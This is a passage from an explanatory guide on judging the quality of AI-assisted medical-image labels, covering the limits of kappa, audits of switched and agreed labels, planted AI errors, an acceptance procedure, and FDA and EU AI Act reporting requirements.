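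The researchers started with an existing set of labels that contained many mistakes. Some treated "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a brain condition, in notes where it meant a type of insulin. After removing the obvious errors, the researchers had 333 labelled mentions in 117 notes. A PhD student reviewed all of them under a physician's guidance. In a separate pass, the same student reviewed only the mentions the software had flagged as doubtful and marked each as correct or incorrect.

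Kappa was 0.454 between the student and the earlier labels, and 0.810 between the student and the labels made with the software's help. Wu and colleagues conclude that this shows "a substantial improvement in annotation quality".

| | Lower kappa (0.454) | Higher kappa (0.810) |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of labels** | The student's | The student's |
| **The other set** | The earlier dataset's | Labels the same student had corrected with the software's help |
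| **Did the student help to make both sets?** | No | Yes |

The higher kappa is therefore partly a measure of how consistently one person gave the same answers. By the switching formula, replacing about 65% of the disputed labels with the student's own verdicts would be enough to raise kappa from 0.454 to 0.810, whether or not those verdicts were right. (A table in the paper gives a kappa of 0.46 for the software alone, so it is not entirely clear whose labels the lower figure describes. The student's corrections contributed to the higher one in either case.)

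The labels may still have improved. The student judged that 55 of 72 flagged annotations were wrong, and the assisted set contained 135 different rare diseases, compared with 120 in the set the student had corrected without the software. The software also reduced the number of annotations to review from 333 to 122. These results are reasonable evidence that the software directs attention to doubtful labels, but they depend on the same student's judgement.

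Scoring the software against labels it helped produce can also overstate its accuracy. Its F1 score was 0.48 against the labels the student corrected alone and 0.59 against those corrected with its help. The scores of two simpler methods rose by only 0.03 and 0.04. Either the software found real mentions that the student missed when working alone, or it biased the student towards its answers, as happened when people corrected the output of grammar programs.

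A second physician who had seen neither set of labels could label a random sample of mentions, including some that the software had not flagged. The researchers could then compare both sets with that physician's labels.

### Auditing the 48 switched labels

Suppose adjudicators label all 80 disputed images in the running example without seeing the AI's or the reader's labels. They find that 26 of the reader's 48 switches to the AI's label were right and 22 were wrong. The reader has made a net gain of four correct labels in 1,000, so accuracy has risen by 0.4 percentage points.

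Even that small gain could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on similar future images runs from a loss of about 1.0 point to a gain of about 1.8 points.

The reader's positive labels increased from 100 to 112, and their correct labels increased by four. The reader therefore found eight more true positives and raised four more false alarms. Eight is a net gain, so the reader may also have withdrawn many correct findings that they first reported. The next table gives one possible breakdown.

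| Reader's decision after seeing the AI's label | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Added a finding (30 images)** | 20 | 10 |
| **Withdrew a finding (18)** | 12 | 6 |
| **Kept a finding the AI had not called (12)** | 9 | 3 |
| **Did not add a finding the AI had called (20)** | 4 | 16 |

The reader was right on 25 of the 32 images where they kept their own label despite the AI's disagreement, but on only 26 of the 48 where they switched to the AI's label. Withdrawing findings did the most harm, because 12 of the 18 withdrawn findings were real.

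The team could let readers add findings after seeing the AI's labels but require a second opinion before they withdraw any. If the reader had kept all 18 findings, they would have had 12 more true positives and 6 more false alarms, and accuracy would have risen by 1.0 point instead of 0.4. Kappa with the AI would have been 0.77 instead of 0.84. With a pass mark of 0.80, the team would have rejected these more accurate labels and accepted the ones the reader actually gave.

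### Checking the images on which everyone agreed

An audit of disputed images cannot reveal findings that both the AI and the reader missed. Suppose the adjudicators also check the 70 images that both had called positive from the start, and all of them show the finding. Adding the 45 positives among the disputed images gives 115 known findings. The reader's final labels include 99 of them, a sensitivity of 86%.

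This assumes that the AI and the reader missed nothing on the 850 images that both called negative from the start. If the adjudicators check a random 100 of those and find nothing, the rate of missed findings could be as high as about 3%, or 25 images, and sensitivity could then be as low as 71%. Checking 300 and finding nothing would reduce the upper limit to about 1%, or 8 images, and raise the lowest plausible sensitivity to about 80%. These figures do not allow for sampling error in the other counts or mistakes by the adjudicators.

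For a rare finding, the team should therefore check far more agreed negatives than agreed positives. Adjudicators should also receive the agreed and disputed images in one shuffled list, because they might look harder at an image if they knew it was disputed.

### Planting errors

Some AI mistakes may be too rare to appear often in an audit, so a team can plant wrong suggestions on images whose true labels it knows, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. Some of these suggestions should omit a real finding and others should mark a normal area. If readers are more likely to accept the AI's misses than its false alarms, a test with only false alarms would give too favourable a result.

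The team also needs to know how well readers do on comparable images without AI suggestions. Suppose they catch 80% of findings unassisted but only 50% when the AI wrongly labels the image negative. The AI in the running example missed 21 of the 115 known findings, or 18%. A 30-point drop on those images would reduce overall sensitivity by about 5 points, which the team can compare with what readers gain when the AI is right.

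Planted errors should be rare enough that readers do not start to distrust the system. The team should tell readers beforehand that some suggestions may be wrong, keep the exercise away from patient care and remove the resulting labels from the final dataset. An estimate from only 20 planted misses will be rough, so pooling results across several readers is better than judging one reader on so few images.

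### A procedure for accepting labels

These checks can be combined into a procedure that a team writes down before labelling starts:

1. **Set the requirements.** Decide what the labels are for, the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, and how many true findings readers may lose because of the AI. If a missed finding is much worse than a false alarm, set a stricter limit for misses.
2. **Run an unassisted pilot.** Have at least two readers label the same images separately. If kappa or positive agreement is lower than the required accuracy implies, examine the disagreements, revise the instructions and repeat the pilot with new images.
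3. **Record labels before and after the AI's suggestion.** Calculate unassisted agreement and the switch rate, separately for findings added and withdrawn. A high switch rate is not itself a reason to reject the labels, but it means that more of them depend on the AI being right.
4. **Audit the switches.** Have adjudicators who have seen no earlier labels judge all the switched images, or a random sample if there are too many. Include images on which the reader resisted the AI.
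5. **Audit the agreements.** Check a random sample of images on which the AI and the reader agreed from the start, and weight the results to match the full set.
6. **Plant errors.** Measure how often readers accept wrong suggestions, and compare this with their unassisted accuracy.
7. **Decide.** Accept the labels if the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity stay above the required minimums and the loss of true findings stays within its limit. If one kind of switch causes most of the harm, change the procedure for that kind and test it on new images.

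In the running example, suppose the team had decided that a reader could withdraw at most 5% of the true findings they first reported. The reader reported 91 and withdrew 12 of them (13%), so the labels fail, even though kappa is 0.84 and overall accuracy rose slightly. The team can correct the 80 adjudicated images now, but it should not label the rest of its archive the same way.

The full procedure requires many readings, and a small team may not be able to complete it. The audit of switches is usually the best place to start because it needs few readings, here only 48 adjudicated images, or 80 if the team includes those on which the reader resisted. A team that cannot check the agreed negatives can still use the labels for some purposes, but it shouldn't claim to know their sensitivity.

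Biopsies or follow-up for even some of the audited images would make the audit more convincing than expert opinion alone.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

Regulators ask developers to explain how they made their labels, but the main US and European texts do not set a minimum kappa. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. It was still a draft in July 2026, and the final version is on FDA's B-list of planned guidance.

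If clinicians set the reference standard, FDA asks for their number and qualifications, the information they received, the grading protocol, and how the manufacturer blinded them and settled disagreements. It also asks how much the clinicians varied, and whether that variation falls within commonly accepted standards for the task. Judging variation by the standards for each task is more sensible than using a single pass mark, though it offers little guidance when a task has no accepted standard. Manufacturers should also describe the uncertainty in the reference standard and have a detailed plan for dealing with incorrect labels.

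The draft recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. That passage does not mention AI suggestions, which can also make annotators less independent, so a manufacturer would do well to report whether annotators were blinded to each other's decisions and to the AI's suggestions.

FDA's final 2022 guidance on detection software recommends that studies usually compare reading with the device to reading without it. It also recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among readers, cases and, where appropriate, the reference standard. An interval calculated as if a panel's labels were certain will be too narrow if another panel would have labelled many of the images differently.

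Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop and test high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable annotation and labelling practices, and datasets that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could include whether "positive" describes the patient or only the image.

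Article 10 requires developers to examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they do when an AI's suggestions shape the labels used to train its next version. Article 10 does not mention kappa, and a high kappa would not show that a dataset is free of errors.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The European Commission may also limit requirements that overlap with product-specific rules offering equal protection, so the details for medical devices could still change.

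*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical library of 60 measures for documenting data quality in medical AI. It lists agreement between raters under "noisy labels" and has a separate category for accuracy, where most measures require a known truth. A team with only agreement figures can therefore report on label noise but has little to report under accuracy.

Researchers who publish their results can also use three reporting checklists. GRRAS, for studies of reliability and agreement, covers whether raters worked independently and how uncertain the estimates are. CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, was updated in 2024 and covers where the reference labels came from and how much annotators varied. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, builds on the older STARD checklist, which covers whether the people who set the reference standard knew the results of the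 test under study. For AI-assisted labels, a team needs to report all of this and exactly when each person saw the AI's output.

### What to report

The following list would let someone else recalculate the agreement statistics and judge what they mean. The entries for the running example are invented.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| **Full table of counts, before and after the AI's labels** | Both positive, only AI positive, only reader positive, both negative: 70, 50, 30, 850 before; 100, 20, 12, 868 after |
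| **Positive rates and estimated prevalence** | AI 12%; reader 10% before and 11.2% after; prevalence at least 11.5% after the audit |
| **Agreement, with intervals** | AI–reader kappa 0.59 (0.51 to 0.68) unassisted and 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) assisted; positive agreement 0.64 and 0.86 |
| **Who saw what, and when** | The reader recorded a label before seeing the AI's; the adjudicators saw neither |
| **The AI's version, threshold and training data** | Version and threshold fixed before the first reading; no training labels from this reader or the adjudicators |
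| **Switches, by direction, and how many were right** | 30 findings added, 20 correctly; 18 withdrawn, 6 correctly |
| **Exclusions, with reasons** | 15 blurred images removed before labelling; none removed because of disagreement |
| **How disputes were settled** | Two adjudicators labelled all 80 disputed images separately; a third decided the 9 on which they differed |
| **Checks on agreed images** | All 70 shared positives confirmed; no findings in a random 300 of the 850 shared negatives |
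| **The acceptance rule and the result** | No more than 5% of true findings withdrawn; failed, at 13% |
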